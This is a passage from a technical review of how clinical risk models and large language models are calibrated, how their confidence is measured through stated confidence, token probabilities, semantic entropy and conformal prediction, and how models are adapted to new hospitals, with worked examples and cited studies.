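Calibration practice varies between fields. *Characterization of Models for Identifying Physical and Cognitive Frailty in Older Adults*, a review of models for frailty in older people with diabetes, found only four studies that did not report calibration. Sixteen relied at least partly on the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed cases in groups of patients and gives a single P value. The test doesn't show how large the error is or whether the predicted risks are too high or too low. It can easily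 miss a serious error in a small study and give a significant result for a trivial error in a very large one.

Ebrahim's simulations support that caution. When the average error was one percentage point, the test detected it 35% of the time, and the best of the 11 tests in the study detected it 56% of the time. A good result on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the probabilities are right. A hospital can learn much more from a curve with its intercept and slope.

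### What recalibration cannot repair

Recalibration cannot improve how a model ranks patients by risk. Updating the intercept keeps patients in the same order, as do logistic recalibration with a positive slope and temperature scaling with a positive temperature. Isotonic regression also keeps the order, except that it can give the same risk to patients whose original predictions differed. If a model has learned to recognise a hospital's scanner instead of the disease, recalibration will correct the average risk for patients scanned on it but will not separate the sick patients from the healthy ones.

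Logistic recalibration can miss a change in one predictor's effect because it multiplies all the weights in a model by the same number. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* updated a British model of the chance of having a baby after IVF in three ways. Updating the intercept barely changed it (from −0.995 to −0.983), so the average prediction was already about right. Logistic recalibration shrank every weight by about a quarter. The researchers then re-estimated each weight separately and found that one predictor, injecting a sperm directly into the egg instead of using ordinary IVF, had lost its effect, with a weight of −0.006 instead of 0.216.

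Every method except the prevalence formula needs local outcomes, which can take a long time to collect. A hospital that uses a ten-year risk model would have to wait ten years for a full set. Treatment can also distort the outcomes. Suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients a 40% risk of dying, and doctors respond with treatment that halves the deaths. The hospital would see 20% of the group die, conclude that the model overestimates risk, and lower its predictions. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 25%, they would then stop treating similar patients, even though the treatment works. Van Calster and colleagues call this a particularly difficult problem because nobody observes what would have happened without treatment.

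A model's predicted risks can also be correct on average but wrong within each group of patients. If a model predicts a 20% risk for each of 500 men and 500 women, and 50 of the men and 150 of the women have the condition, it predicts the correct total of 200 cases. The O:E ratio is 1 and the pooled calibration curve is perfect, although the true risks are 10% for men and 30% for women. Recalibrating on all the patients together would change nothing. Researchers have to check each group separately, as a Mount Sinai Health System team did in *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* for a model already in use.

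A hospital can fit a separate correction for each group. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) fits a different intercept and slope for each diagnosis. But 500 patients spread evenly over ten diagnoses leave only 50 for each correction, and in Ebrahim's simulations, samples of 100 usually made calibration worse. For small groups, updating the intercept is safer than updating the slope, and pooling cases with similar hospitals may be safer still. If there are still too few cases, the hospital can tell its doctors that nobody has been able to check the model's percentages for those patients.

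## Judging how far a language model's confidence can be trusted

A risk model's percentage estimates the probability of one event, such as death within 30 days, while an LLM's percentage usually estimates the chance that its own answer is right. Suppose an LLM answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence each time and gets 70 right. Its confidence is 20 points too high, and a doctor who expected 10 wrong answers would get 30. With only 100 questions, the true gap between confidence and accuracy could be anywhere from about 12 to 30 points.

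Doctors also need to know which answers to check. Suppose an LLM gives every answer 90% confidence, but only 70 of 100 are right. Lowering each figure to 70% makes the average confidence accurate but doesn't help doctors find the 30 wrong answers. Researchers therefore also calculate the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

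### Four ways to measure confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to prompt it to answer and then rate its certainty from 0 to 100. The rating is also generated text, so it may not reflect how the model arrived at the answer.

Software can also read the probability that the model gave to the words of its answer. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the letter C serves as the confidence in answer C. Free text is harder because several wordings can share the probability. If a model gives "heart attack" 40% and "myocardial infarction" 35%, its total for the diagnosis is 75%, which is higher than either figure alone. Single letters can cause the same problem. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested Jais, a model adapted for Arabic, which often answered Arabic questions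 with an Arabic letter instead of a Latin one. Counting only Latin letters captured 48% of the probability, while counting both alphabets captured 93%. For 35% of the questions, the choice of method changed the model's apparent answer.

A third measure is how often repeated runs agree, but in free text the same answer can appear in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by measuring the spread of meanings. A second language model groups the answers that mean the same thing. If p_m is the share of answers with meaning m, then:

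semantic entropy = − Σ p_m ln p_m

Suppose a hospital asks an LLM ten times for the most likely cause of a patient's chest pain. Six answers mean a heart attack, in three wordings that appear twice each. Three answers, all worded the same way, mean a blood clot in the lung, and one means a panic attack. Grouped by meaning, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning. Counting each wording separately would raise the entropy from 0.90 to 1.56, although the medical disagreement is the same.

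Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch confabulations, their term for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, and so tend to change from run to run. A mistake the model makes every time, such as recommending a drug from a withdrawn guideline, gives an entropy of 0.

Many commercial interfaces hide the word probabilities. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) had to leave Claude and Gemini out of *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* for this reason. According to the documentation of AI SDK, a toolkit for building software on AI models, GPT-6 and later models do not provide them either. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report getting some probabilities from GPT-5.1 but an error message from other models in the GPT-5 series. A safety check that relies on word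 probabilities could therefore stop working after an upgrade.

Stated confidence, agreement and semantic entropy need only the model's text, so they work through any interface. Agreement and semantic entropy take more computation because the model must answer each question several times. The temperature setting has no effect on GPT-6, so a hospital can repeat a question but can't adjust how much the answers vary. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can use all four measures.

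### Why the probability of a word is not the risk of a disease

If an LLM is asked whether a patient has sepsis, the probability it assigns to the word "yes" shouldn't be treated as the patient's risk. An LLM learns how often words follow each other in text, not how often patients with certain findings turn out to have a disease. Its probability also doesn't account for how common sepsis is on a particular ward, which affects the patient's risk.

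*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 660 patients at an American medical centre. Physicians had reviewed the records and found sepsis in 43% of the patients, an abnormal heart rhythm in 16% and heart failure in 11%. The researchers turned each patient's vital signs and laboratory results into a sentence and gave it to two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B. For each disease, they read the probability the model assigned to "yes" and separately asked it to state its probability as a percentage.

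Neither the word probabilities nor the stated percentages were useful for ranking patients. Their average AUROCs were 0.50 and 0.51, about the same as chance. The word probabilities all fell between 32.3% and 33.7%, so the models gave every patient nearly the same risk. For Mistral, this nearly constant estimate happened to be close to the true rate of sepsis, so the calibration error was only 0.07. The error was 0.18 for heart rhythm and 0.21 for heart failure, about the difference between 33% and the true rates.

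The stated percentages were also unstable. When Gao and colleagues added the patient's sex to the text, Llama 3's calibration error for heart failure fell from 0.77 to 0.01. A model can achieve an error near zero by giving every patient a risk of 11%, so the lower error doesn't necessarily mean better predictions.

The models' internal numerical representations, called embeddings, did contain useful information. Gao and colleagues trained a conventional classifier to predict patients' diagnoses from the embeddings. For sepsis, this classifier ranked patients almost as well as one trained on the raw measurements. This method requires access to the model's internals and to local outcomes, and a hospital that has both could train a conventional model on the raw measurements instead.

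Clinicians are also an imperfect standard. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023) compared 100 runs of GPT-4 with 553 clinicians on five short cases. In the pneumonia case, the reference risk before testing was 25% to 42%, but the median estimate was 72% for GPT-4 and 80% for clinicians. After a negative test, the reference risk was 10% to 19%, and the median estimates were 25% for GPT-4 and 50% for clinicians. GPT-4 was closer both times, but a doctor who used its figures would still have overestimated the risk.

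### How closely stated confidence matches accuracy

On exam questions, the stated confidence of recent models is fairly close to their accuracy. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical exam questions, with 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered a question, then received its answer again and rated its confidence in it from 0 to 100. The table shows averages across the specialties.

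| Model | Right answers (%) | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 12.7 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but the fifth best calibrated, because it was overconfident. Calibration varied more by specialty than by model. Average error ranged from 4.1 points for skin conditions to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Boie and colleagues did not control for how difficult the questions were, so the specialty itself may not be the cause.

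Part of each figure is noise, because even a perfectly calibrated model with an accuracy of about 90% would show an average error of 2 points or more by chance on 100 questions. The results for skin conditions are therefore close to the best this test could show. A low calibration error also does not show that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Calibration was much worse on a task outside exams. Jeon and Lee (2025), in *A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities*, asked Google's Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma, to find the sentences in 50 trial reports that met particular items in CONSORT, a checklist of what the report of a randomised trial should contain. The calibration error was 0.777 for Gemma 3 and 0.742 for MedGemma.

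Jeon and Lee measured how far the sentences the models chose overlapped with those that experts had picked, on a strict scale from 0 to 1. The models averaged 0.062 and 0.089, while their average stated confidence was 83.9% and 83.1%. Subtracting the overlap from the confidence gives the reported errors exactly, so a less strict measure of overlap would have made the errors smaller. Because answers were not marked as right or wrong, these figures don't mean that the models were wrong three quarters of the time when they stated high confidence.

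Other results from the study are better evidence that the confidence was unreliable. The rank correlation between confidence and overlap was only 0.18 for Gemma and 0.08 for MedGemma, where 1 would mean that higher confidence always went with better answers. Confidence also varied greatly with the prompt. MedGemma's average confidence was 94% and Gemma's was 70% when the prompt included worked examples, but 75% and 91% when it told the models to act as an auditor. A correction a hospital worked out for one prompt would therefore be wrong for the other.

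### Finding the wrong answers

Where word probabilities are available, they usually separate right and wrong answers better than stated confidence does. Bentegeac and colleagues compared the two in nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The models nearly always stated a confidence above 80%, in multiples of five. For GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.87 for the probability of the answer letter. The corresponding values were 0.58 and 0.84 for Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.51 and 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model.

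The advantage shrank on questions from mainland China's licensing exam, where the AUROC of the letter's probability fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored 0.73 on the American questions. A hospital working in Chinese could not have relied on the American result for these small models.

Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that word probabilities were a poor guide to whether a model's answer was right. They had ten open models write long answers to 1,810 questions from 11 specialties, then averaged the probability over all the words in each answer. The probabilities of most words in an explanation have little to do with whether the diagnosis is right, which may explain why the results differ from those for a single answer letter. Semantic entropy over ten runs gave the best results overall.

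A model's accuracy was a poor guide to how reliable its confidence was. Llama 3.2 3B answered only about half of the obstetrics and gynaecology questions correctly, but its semantic entropy separated right and wrong answers better than any other model's. OpenBioLLM, a large model fine-tuned on medical text, was the most accurate on questions about procedures, but it had the worst calibration and discrimination on these questions. A hospital therefore needs to test a model's confidence on the type of question it plans to ask.

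For two reasoning models, Testoni and Calixto also tried a measure that needs less computation. They counted the words, questions and uses of "Wait" in each model's written reasoning. A simple formula based on these counts, fitted to 40% of the answers and tested on the rest, nearly matched semantic entropy while needing only a single run. The method works only if the provider shows the reasoning.

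### Recalibrating and training

The methods used for risk models also work on an LLM's confidence. A hospital can put its own questions to the LLM, have clinicians mark the answers, and replace each stated confidence level with the share of answers at that level that were right. In the opening example, 90% would become 70%. For logistic recalibration, the hospital first has to cap stated confidence at, say, 99%, because 100% has infinite log-odds.

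Recalibration helps little if a model nearly always states the same confidence. In Bentegeac's test, GPT-3.5's typical confidence was 100%, but it was right about 60% of the time. Recalibration would change almost every confidence figure to about 60%, and doctors still could not tell which answers to check.

Mariya's study shows the same limit with word probabilities. It applied temperature scaling to two small models, Jais and Qwen2.5, on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic questions.

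| Model and language | Right answers (%) | Error before | Error after | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, English | 56.1 | 38.8 | 6.8 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5, Arabic | 43.0 | 48.7 | 3.5 | 0.65 |
| Jais, English | 36.9 | 24.4 | 4.2 | 0.60 |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8 | 30.8 | 4.2 | 0.58 |

Scaling with one number per model and language removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error. But after scaling, Jais had a confidence of roughly 30% on 98% of the Arabic test questions, close to the 24% accuracy expected from guessing. Its calibration error was low because it was almost equally unsure of everything. The English and Arabic questions came from different exams, so the table does not show the effect of language alone.

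Developers can instead train a model to recognise when a diagnosis is uncertain. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* describes ConfiDx, a set of models fine-tuned to do this. On records from MIMIC, a database of American hospital patients, the best model without this training scored 0.057 for recognising uncertainty, and the fine-tuned models scored 0.594 to 0.658. The measure presumably requires more than a yes or no, since guessing would otherwise score higher than 0.057. Much of the gain could come from the models learning what counts as a correct answer on the test.

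Even when calibration improves, a model's confidence may still not show which of its answers to the hardest questions are right. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) examined ways to improve the confidence models state when answering questions about medical images. On MedXpertQA, a question set that requires several steps of clinical reasoning, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance under every method.

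### Declining to answer

A hospital can set a cut-off and have the system pass a question to a clinician whenever confidence falls below it. This prevents some errors but also withholds right answers. The table applies to 1,000 questions the rates that Bentegeac and colleagues found for GPT-4o, which was right 89% of the time.

| Cut-off based on | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Right answers withheld |
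|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 110 | 0 |
| Stated confidence | 616 | 29 | 303 |
| Word probability | 717 | 14 | 187 |

Word probability is better on every measure, but clinicians would still have to handle 283 questions to avoid 96 errors. The researchers chose both cut-offs using the same questions on which they measured the results, so a hospital should expect somewhat worse performance. With a weaker model, clinicians would have to handle a larger share of the questions. Mariya cut Qwen's error rate on English questions from 43.9% to 9.8%, but only by keeping the fifth of answers in which the model was most confident.

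Another approach is to let the model decide when to abstain, but current evidence is discouraging. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to remove details needed to answer exam questions, then gave the models being tested the option to abstain. Human reviewers thought abstaining was right in 77.55% of the cases they examined, but the models abstained in only 13.16% of those. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement.

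When a model abstained, the reviewers agreed 71.43% of the time. Machcha and colleagues take this to mean that unnecessary abstention is rare, but abstaining at random would have been right about 78% of the time. The percentages could come from as few as 49 cases, with seven abstentions, five of them justified. If the sample was that small, the study can't show whether the models abstained in the right cases, though it does suggest they answer far too often when information is missing.

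### Returning a set of answers

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It needs calibration cases with known answers. The software scores each case as one minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer.

Suppose a hospital has 99 such cases and wants the set to contain the right answer 90% of the time. It ranks the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, which might be 0.92. For a new question, it then keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.92 = 0.08, or 8%. If the model gives four diagnoses 70%, 20%, 7% and 3%, the system returns the first two.

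If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which would put the right answer in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. For m calibration cases and an error rate α, the cutoff is the score at rank (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

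The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, but a hospital has only one. If that sample has 99 cases, the long-run share of sets that contain the right answer could easily be as low as 84% or as high as 95%. The guarantee is also an average over patients, so the sets can miss the right answer more often for some diseases than for others.

A set can meet the guarantee but include too many options to be useful. In Mariya's study, the sets contained the right answer almost exactly as often as intended in all 24 tests. But at the 90% level, where randomly chosen sets would need to include 90% of the options, Qwen's sets included an average of 63% in English and 78% in Arabic, and Jais's included 86% and 89%.

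The usual method needs word probabilities and a fixed list of answers. Testoni and Calixto instead sampled 20 answers per question, which would also work through a closed interface. With a 90% target, DeepSeek-R1-70B reached 93.8% with an average of 1.18 answers per set, but Llama 3.1 70B reached only 85.5% with an average of 1.08. When a model rarely varies its answers, sampling produces few alternatives to include in the set.

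### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The proof of the guarantee fails when new cases come from a different source, as they do when a system moves to another hospital. A change in prevalence alone can break the guarantee. Suppose the prediction sets contain the right answer for 92% of healthy patients and 72% of sick ones. If 10% of patients are sick, overall coverage is 90%. At a hospital where 40% are sick, it falls to 84%, although the model works just as well on each type of patient. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee failed under changes in the images as well as in the mix of diseases. A hospital that knows its own mix of diseases can reweight the calibration cases to match.

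Moving a model to a different patient population can do far more damage. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested conventional models for chronic kidney disease. On data like those used for calibration, the prediction sets contained the right answer up to 97% of the time. On MIMIC patients, they contained it only 22% to 25% of the time, against a target of 90%. Two of the models returned a single answer for at least 99% of these patients, so their predictions would have looked certain despite being wrong about three quarters of the time. The paper proposes using this kind of drop as a warning that a model is outside its valid range, but a hospital can measure it only after learning the patients' true diagnoses.

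An LLM's coverage guarantee can fail even when the patients stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models while changing only how the software ran them, such as the temperature or numerical precision. When the settings matched those used for calibration, the prediction sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst result was 50.8%. A provider that changes such settings without notice could therefore break the guarantee.

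*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the method to new settings by giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. On a general exam benchmark, this came closer to the target than the standard method did. Reweighting helps when a hospital asks a different mix of questions, but not when a new guideline changes the right answers, because the most similar calibration questions would still carry the old answers. The hospital would then need newly marked cases. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions* recommends collecting them after any shift, but warns that doing so for every new setting could be a very large burden.

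## Adapting a model to a new hospital or patient group

When a model does badly on a hospital's own patients, the hospital can reject it or try to change it. How the model can be changed depends on the data available. Before installation, the developer may have no data from the site. Soon afterwards, the hospital usually has plenty of scans and records but few labelled cases (those with a confirmed answer), because labelling takes specialists' time or months of follow-up. The hospital can correct the model's output with a few labelled cases and retrain the model with many.

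### No data from the new site

A developer with data from several hospitals can try to prepare a model for a hospital outside that data, which researchers call domain generalisation. Ordinary training pools the data and minimises the average error. Other methods take account of which site each record came from. GroupDRO gives extra weight to the site where the model currently does worst. CORAL makes the model's internal features have the same averages and correlations at every site. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same formula predicts best at every site, which should rule out a shortcut that works at only one hospital.

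For years, these methods failed to beat ordinary training consistently. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight special methods on seven collections of non-medical images. The researchers trained 45,900 neural networks, each time leaving out one kind of image, such as sketches, for testing. Carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best special methods. Its network was larger than those in most earlier studies, so some of the gains those studies reported may have come from comparing a new method with a weak baseline.

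Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues made a similar comparison on clinical data in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021). In one test, they trained models to detect pneumonia using two American collections of chest X-rays, then tested them on PadChest, a collection from outside the United States. Ordinary training reached an AUROC of 0.718 and CORAL 0.756, while six other special methods scored between 0.600 and 0.727. A model trained on PadChest images reached 0.841, so CORAL closed about a third of the gap between ordinary training and training on PadChest. But when the models recognised eight findings at once, CORAL scored slightly lower than ordinary training (0.855 compared with 0.862).

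Results were similar when data changed over time. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) predicted four outcomes for intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital between 2017 and 2019. Models trained on data from 2008–2016 with methods designed to handle such changes did about as well as models trained on the same years in the ordinary way. Some of these methods also used 100 to 1,500 unlabelled records from the later period, and the number of records made no meaningful difference. Recent labelled data helped more. Extending the training data from 2008–2010 to 2008–2016 raised the AUROC by up to 0.049, and training on patients from 2017–2019 raised it by up to another 0.071.

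Special methods did help when Zhang and colleagues created an extreme shortcut. They added an artificial feature to the records of intensive-care patients that matched the outcome (death or survival) for 80% to 100% of patients in the training regions but only 10% in the test region. A model trained the ordinary way relied on this feature and had an AUROC of 0.305, far worse than chance. The best special method reached 0.400, still worse than chance, while a model that never saw the feature reached about 0.87. In a related experiment, the researchers made the strength of a false link vary more between the training regions. This raised the AUROC of ordinary training from 0.388 to 0.556, because a link that changes from place to place is less useful to the model during training.

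Results since then are mixed. *EMGBench* (2024), a benchmark for electrical signals from muscles, found that IRM and CORAL performed about as well as ordinary training. *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that IRM and a related method clearly beat ordinary training on a set of medical images. That paper proposes a new method of the same family, so the result needs to be repeated independently. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) argues that making features the same across sites does not solve the problem by itself.

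Pretraining looks more promising. According to *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, models that first learn from large numbers of unlabelled health records lose less performance as patients and practice change. If a developer has no data from the new site, a sensible default is ordinary training on data from varied hospitals, starting from a pretrained model where a good one exists.

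### Scans or records without diagnoses

Once a model is running silently at a hospital, staff can set an alert threshold by workload, even without diagnoses. If nurses can check 20 extra patients a day, the hospital picks the score that 20 patients a day exceed. This sets the number of alarms, but the hospital still doesn't know how many sick patients score below the threshold.

If the new site has a different mix of patients, the developer can retrain the model with more weight on the old patients who resemble the new ones. An old patient with findings x gets the weight:

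w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Here p_new(x) and p_old(x) are how common those findings are at the new and old sites. Suppose 80% of patients at the old site and 40% at the new site are under 65. Each patient under 65 from the old site then gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each older patient from that site gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. Counting patients this way is impractical when a record has hundreds of measurements, so developers train a classifier to tell the two sites' records apart. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of records from each site and gives a record a probability c of coming from the new site, that record's weight is c / (1 − c).

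Reweighting makes the data less informative because a few patients with large weights dominate the result. The effective number of patients is (Σw)² / Σw². For the 1,000 patients from the old hospital in this example, that is 1,000² / 2,000 = 500. Reweighting also cannot make up for types of patients the old hospital never saw. If that hospital treated no children, p_old(x) is zero for every child and the weight is undefined.

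Reweighting also assumes that patients with the same findings have the same risk at both sites, which is false when prevalence differs. Suppose a test is positive in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. If the disease affects 10% of patients at the old site and 40% at the new one, the share of positive tests rises from 17% to 38%. Reweighting multiplies the weight of old-site patients with positive tests by 38/17, or 2.24. But only 47% of those patients had the disease, and giving them all the same extra weight doesn't change that share. At the new site, 84% of patients with positive tests have the disease, so the reweighted model would badly underestimate their risk.

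If only prevalence has changed, the developer can weight patients by outcome instead of by findings, which does the same job as the prevalence correction described earlier. Unlabelled data can even supply the new prevalence π. The share of positive tests must equal 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π), so with 38% positive:

π = (0.38 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.40

However, the same 38% positive rate could occur at a hospital where a positive test still means a 47% risk, and prevalence there would be only 19%. The unlabelled test results would be identical in both cases, so the hospital has to confirm some diagnoses to find out which correction is right.

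A different approach retrains a neural network so that its features no longer reveal which site a patient came from. The training minimises a sum of two errors:

L = L_cls + λ L_adapt

L_cls is the error on labelled cases from the old site, L_adapt measures how much the features differ between the sites, and λ sets the weight of that difference. In the adversarial version, a second network learns to identify the site from the features, while the main network is trained to produce features that predict the disease without revealing the site.

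Different prevalence causes trouble here too. If the features have exactly the same distribution at both sites, a model with one threshold must flag the same share of patients at each. Suppose 10% of patients at one site and 40% at the other have the disease, and the model flags 25% at both. At least 15% of patients at the first site get a false alarm, and the model misses at least 15% at the second. In general:

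error rate at old site + error rate at new site ≥ |π_old − π_new|

For the two hospitals that supplied Zech's pneumonia X-rays, where prevalence was 34.2% and 1.2%, the error rates would add up to at least 33 percentage points. A model that called every X-ray normal would do almost as well, with a total of 35.4. Separate thresholds for the two hospitals would remove this limit, but the features would still have to make some sick patients at one hospital look like healthy patients at the other. Matching sick patients with sick patients and healthy with healthy would avoid that, but it requires the missing diagnoses or the model's predictions of them.

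In practice, developers match the features only partly, and adaptation often helps somewhat. *M3DA* (2025), a benchmark for models that outline structures in three-dimensional scans, found that the best method closed 62% of the performance gap between settings on average.

Choosing among adapted models is harder, because λ, the method and the length of training all affect the result. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained more than 80,000 models, using ten adaptation methods and eleven moves between sets of brain scans, chest X-rays and eye images. When they used the new site's labels to pick the best model, its balanced accuracy averaged 84.5%, close to the 87.5% of models trained on that site's labelled data. A hospital without labels has to rely on indirect signs, such as each model's confidence on the new images. Even when the researchers used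 the sign that worked best for each move, the chosen model was on average 6.4 points worse than the best one available.

Xiong and colleagues' results for a move between two phases of an Alzheimer's research project suggest that adaptation can lead to a worse model. The best adapted model scored 93.2%, but the best method for selecting a model without labels picked one that scored 85.7%. For three of the eight selection methods listed for this move, the adapted model the method picked scored one to four points lower than the unadapted model it picked. Results varied by more than that between repeats, so the difference could be chance, but a hospital without labels could not tell whether adaptation had helped.

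Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, combined the signs. They used each sign to pick one model from every adaptation method, then averaged the picked models' predictions for each patient to get a provisional diagnosis. The hospital then uses the single model that agrees best with these provisional diagnoses. Over seven moves, this left a gap of 6.4 points to the best available model, compared with 9.3 for the best single sign. Choosing by agreement is risky if most of the models share a mistake, such as relying on the same shortcut. It also takes a lot of computing, because nine methods with three values of λ require 27 training runs. At 6 to 15 hours each for brain scans, a single pass would take one graphics card one to two and a half weeks.

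### A few confirmed cases

Confirmed cases make four kinds of change possible, from setting a new threshold to rebuilding the model completely. Larger changes can fix more problems, but they need more data and can do more damage.

| Change | What the hospital needs | Main cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| New alert threshold | Scores, and enough cases to measure sensitivity | Staff time for review | More missed cases or more false alarms |
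| Recalibration | Outcomes for several hundred patients | Waiting for outcomes | Worse probabilities if the sample is small |
| Fine-tuning | Labelled cases and access to the model's weights | Expert labelling, computing and new tests | Losses on earlier patients or other tasks |
| Full retraining | Usually thousands of labelled cases | Nearly as much as building a new model | New local shortcuts, and old test results no longer apply |

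A local threshold is the first thing to try if the model still ranks patients well. Epic's second sepsis model and Mia both ranked patients well but needed local thresholds. Changing a threshold takes almost no computing and is easy to reverse, but it can't improve the ranking.

A threshold chosen from too few cases is unreliable. If a hospital has 20 confirmed cases and picks the score that 12 of them reach, sensitivity appears to be 60%, but on future patients it could easily be 40% or 75%. Until it has more cases, the hospital could set the threshold lower than these cases suggest, if staff can handle the extra alarms.

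When doctors use the model's predicted percentages directly, the hospital has to recalibrate the model, not just choose a new threshold. Ebrahim recommends having at least about 500 local patients for logistic recalibration. A hospital with fewer should change only the intercept.

A small number of labels can also help in choosing a model. Xiong and colleagues found that using a few labels narrowed but didn't close the gap left by label-free selection. With 50 labelled scans, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Fifty scans are therefore enough to avoid a model that is 15 points worse than the best one, but not to choose between two that differ by 3 points.

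### Repairing one stage for a new eye scanner

Fine-tuning or retraining becomes necessary when the model can no longer interpret its input correctly. If the change affects only one part of the system, a developer may be able to retrain only that part. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system designed to allow this. The system analyses optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use light to make three-dimensional images of the retina. One network turns the scan into a map that labels each point as one of 15 types of tissue, disease or image fault. A second network uses the map to recommend an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only.

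The system recommended the wrong referral for 55 (5.5%) of 997 patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London who were scanned on the type of device used in training. The two best retina specialists were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8% of cases when they saw only the scan. The system's error rate was 46.6% for 116 other patients, who were scanned on another manufacturer's device. The tissue looked different in these scans, and the first network had wrongly identified the differences as extra layers of the retina.

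De Fauw and colleagues then had people label tissue in 152 scans from the new device, but only in three or four slices per scan, 527 in total. They retrained the first network on these scans together with the 877 from the original device. Including the original scans makes the network less likely to lose its ability to read scans from that device. They did not retrain the second network. The error rate on the same 116 patients fell to 3.4%, or four wrong referrals.

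With only four errors, the true error rate on the new device could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so the 3.4% does not show that the system works better there than on the old device. The fall from 46.6% is far too large to be due to chance. The method also avoided a lot of labelling, because the second network had already learned from 14,884 scans with known referral decisions and needed no more. Six labelled scans from a third manufacturer's device lowered the error rate on that device from 16.4% to 9.8%, but this trial used only 61 scans in all, so the difference is about four patients.

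The repair worked because the developers had used one network to map the tissue in the scan and a second to recommend a referral from that map. The patients, hospital and referral rules stayed the same, so only the first network needed retraining. At a hospital with different referral rules, the second might have needed retraining too. De Fauw and colleagues point out that a tissue map may leave out information needed for other diagnoses. On the original device, a single network that went directly from scan to referral had the same 5.5% error rate, so the two-stage design did not reduce accuracy there.

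The system also had a warning sign that did not depend on diagnoses. It used five versions of the first network, which produced very different tissue maps for scans from the new device. After retraining, the maps matched on most structures. A hospital could watch for such differences after buying a scanner, although the networks can also produce matching maps that are wrong.

### Retraining on local patients

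ELDER-ICU, a model that predicts which intensive-care patients aged 65 and over will die in hospital, needed more extensive updating. Its developers built it using data from American hospitals. *Multicenter validation and updating of the ELDER-ICU model for severity assessment* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it at 12 centres in four countries. The AUROC was between 0.804 and 0.864 at the American and Austrian centres, 0.753 in South Korea and 0.698 in China.

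The researchers tried recalibration, incremental training (which continues from the existing model) and full retraining. Full retraining raised the AUROC by 0.066 at the South Korean site and 0.076 at the Chinese site, to about 0.82 and 0.77. Incremental training improved performance at most centres. Recalibration with Platt scaling or isotonic regression generally improved the predicted probabilities, but on its own it would have left the model almost as poor at ranking patients at the two Asian sites as before. A hospital that checked only the calibration curve afterwards could have missed this larger problem.

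Even after retraining, the Chinese result was lower than all the American and Austrian results. Death may be harder to predict among the patients in the Chinese data, or their records may contain less of the information needed to predict it. More training on the same data would not solve either problem.

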